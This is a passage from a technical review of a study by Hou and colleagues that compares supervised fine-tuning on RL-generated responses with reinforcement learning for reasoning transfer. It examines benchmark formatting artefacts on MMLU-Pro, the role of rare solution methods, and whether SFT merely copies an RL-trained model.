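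A stronger teacher was thus a worse source of responses than a model closer to the one in training. The gap was smaller when Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which belongs to the same family as the teacher, Qwen3-14B. It scored 39.7 when trained on Qwen3-14B's responses and 42.1 when trained on responses from its own RL-trained version, a gap of 2.4 points instead of 7.0. This suggests that using responses from the same model family limits the loss, but the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in other ways.

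Some variety in the responses seemed to help. With the smaller sets, the best mixture took 30% of its responses from Qwen3-14B and scored 40.1. With the larger sets, a 10% share was best, and higher shares lowered the score to 42.9 and then 41.3.

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT with the best mixture generalises better than RL, but their results support a tie more than a win for SFT. SFT leads by only 0.6 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead is about as large as its uncertainty. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, because Hou and colleagues didn't repeat the training with other random seeds. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture took half of its responses from each source and scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL.

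### Two benchmarks behind most of the gap

The averages also hide some oddly low scores. The model trained with SFT on the smaller Qwen3-14B set scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question, where guessing should score about 10%. A model that simply didn't know the answers would do better than 1.1%, so many of the SFT model's answers were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The same problem appears on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the exam.

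These two benchmarks account for most of RL's lead over SFT on the smaller sets. Taking them out of the average gives:

| Training | All twelve benchmarks | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, 15,000 from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, 15,000 from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 15,000, 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |

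SFT on the best small mixture was 3.7 points behind RL, but almost all of that gap comes from one exam and its variant. On the other ten benchmarks, the gap was only 0.2 points. The larger sets may therefore have helped partly by teaching the model to finish its answers in the expected form, which is a useful skill but not general reasoning.

Formatting may not be the whole explanation. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained with SFT on the RL-trained model's responses scored 19.4%, compared with 9.2% for the untrained model and 45.7% for the RL-trained model. Checking a sample of the failed answers by hand would show how many were wrong and how many were only unreadable.

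### Repeated responses and wrong ones

Training on 138,000 responses also takes more updates than training on 15,000. Hou and colleagues ran two further comparisons to separate the number of distinct responses from the amount of training. In one, they trained on the 39,623 correct responses three times, for 118,869 training examples, close to the 138,264 in the full set. In the other, they kept a half, a quarter or an eighth of the rollouts and trained for two, four or eight passes respectively.

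Transfer was worse with these smaller sets than with the full set, even though the amount of training was about the same. So additional responses helped more than repeated ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the additional responses helped by reducing overfitting or by covering more ways of solving the problems.

It is more surprising that adding wrong responses improved transfer. They make up about 71% of the full set, and SFT makes them more likely, while RL makes them less likely. Hou and colleagues suggest that most of the reasoning before a wrong final answer is sound. They had two larger Qwen models judge 10,000 wrong responses from each source, and the models rated the intermediate steps as correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases.

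They also replaced about 10,000 of the wrong responses with new correct ones, and the transfer score was 43.4, compared with 43.7 without the replacement. This suggests that the wrong responses did no particular harm, but only about a tenth of them were replaced. If the result holds more widely, SFT can match RL on these benchmarks without making wrong answers less likely, which is the only ingredient that belongs purely to RL's objective.

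### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think that larger sets help because they contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each response and grouped the labels into 138 methods, such as modular arithmetic, symmetry and proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and many were rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. One response per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, eight responses per problem covered 132, and the rollouts from the RL run covered 137.

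Part of this increase comes from how coverage is measured. To reach 100 appearances, a method has to appear in about 0.7% of 14,500 responses, but only about 0.07% of 138,000. A larger sample from the same source will therefore cover more methods even if the mix of methods stays the same.

In a more direct test, Hou and colleagues generated further responses with the RL-trained model and kept only those that used common methods. They trained one model on these responses and another on the usual ones, then counted how often each model used rare methods in the tests.

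| Test | Rare methods in training | Uses of rare methods | Uses in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Fewer | 455 | 40 |
| MMLU-Pro | Usual number | 550 | 108 |
| MMLU-Pro+ | Fewer | 431 | 21 |
| MMLU-Pro+ | Usual number | 589 | 84 |

Training on rare methods made the model use them more. But on MMLU-Pro, total uses rose by only 21%, while uses in correct answers rose by 170%. Most of the increase in correct answers using these methods must therefore come from the model succeeding more often when it used them. Better formatting could have contributed to this, since both tests are variants of the exam where unreadable answers seem common. Comparing overall accuracy on the other ten benchmarks with and without rare methods in training would better test whether those methods help transfer.

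Hou and colleagues also analyse a very simple network mathematically. Each problem has K solution methods, and a cue in the prompt points to each one. Typical training prompts contain many of the cues, while a test prompt contains only one, so the model has to know that particular method. Let p be the share of the training answers to a problem that use a given method. After a single training step, with K large, SFT succeeds on a method if

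$$p \ge \frac{1}{\log K}$$

and gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half if

$$p \le \frac{1}{K}$$

With 138 methods, these thresholds would be about 20% and 0.7%. RL succeeds on every method because it rewards all correct answers equally and so learns all the methods equally.

This result explains why the mix of methods matters, but it gives less support to the claim about dataset size. The thresholds depend on p, and adding responses from the same source doesn't change the expected value of p. Under this theory, a larger dataset helps only if the smaller one happened to miss some methods or if the added responses come from a more varied source. The analysis also assumes that RL uses the exact expected reward over all possible answers, whereas real RL learns only from the rollouts it samples and so can miss rare methods too.

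### How reinforcement learning enters through the data

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, SFT matched RL only when at least half of its responses came from a model that had already been trained with RL. SFT on unfiltered samples from an RL-trained model has its lowest expected loss when the new model reproduces the RL-trained one, just as BCT pulls a model towards the original model's answers. With enough samples, SFT should therefore score about the same as RL, and its 43.7 against RL's 43.8 is what a good copy would achieve. The set of 138,000 isn't an unfiltered sample, because Hou and colleagues controlled the number of right and wrong responses to each problem, but they took those numbers from the RL run too.

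Hou and colleagues object to calling their method distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. They point out that they filtered the responses and trained on maths but tested on other subjects. Neither point shows that SFT could have worked without RL. RL had already shaped the responses they filtered, and a copy of a model that transfers well should also transfer well.

The experiment shows that the standard cross-entropy loss isn't what prevents transfer. Changing the source of the 138,000 responses changed the score by 7.0 points, while switching from RL to SFT on the RL-trained model's own responses changed it by 0.1. Training with cross-entropy can therefore teach a model what another model learned through RL, at least when both start from the same model.

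This could be useful to a developer who already has an RL-trained model, because SFT is simpler to run, but a developer without one would still have to train it. Producing the 138,000 responses took a full RL run plus the compute to sample them, so matching the number of rollouts used in training leaves most of the compute behind SFT out of the comparison.

A better test of whether RL is necessary would sample the responses from Qwen2.5-7B before any RL. With enough attempts, this original model should solve many of the same problems, and a program could keep the same number of correct responses for each. If a model fine-tuned on these responses with SFT also scored about 43.8, the number and selection of responses would be enough to explain the gain. If it scored well below that, RL must have produced responses that the original model rarely writes. The developer could then repeat the process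 with samples from the fine-tuned model, but each round would make the procedure more like RL.
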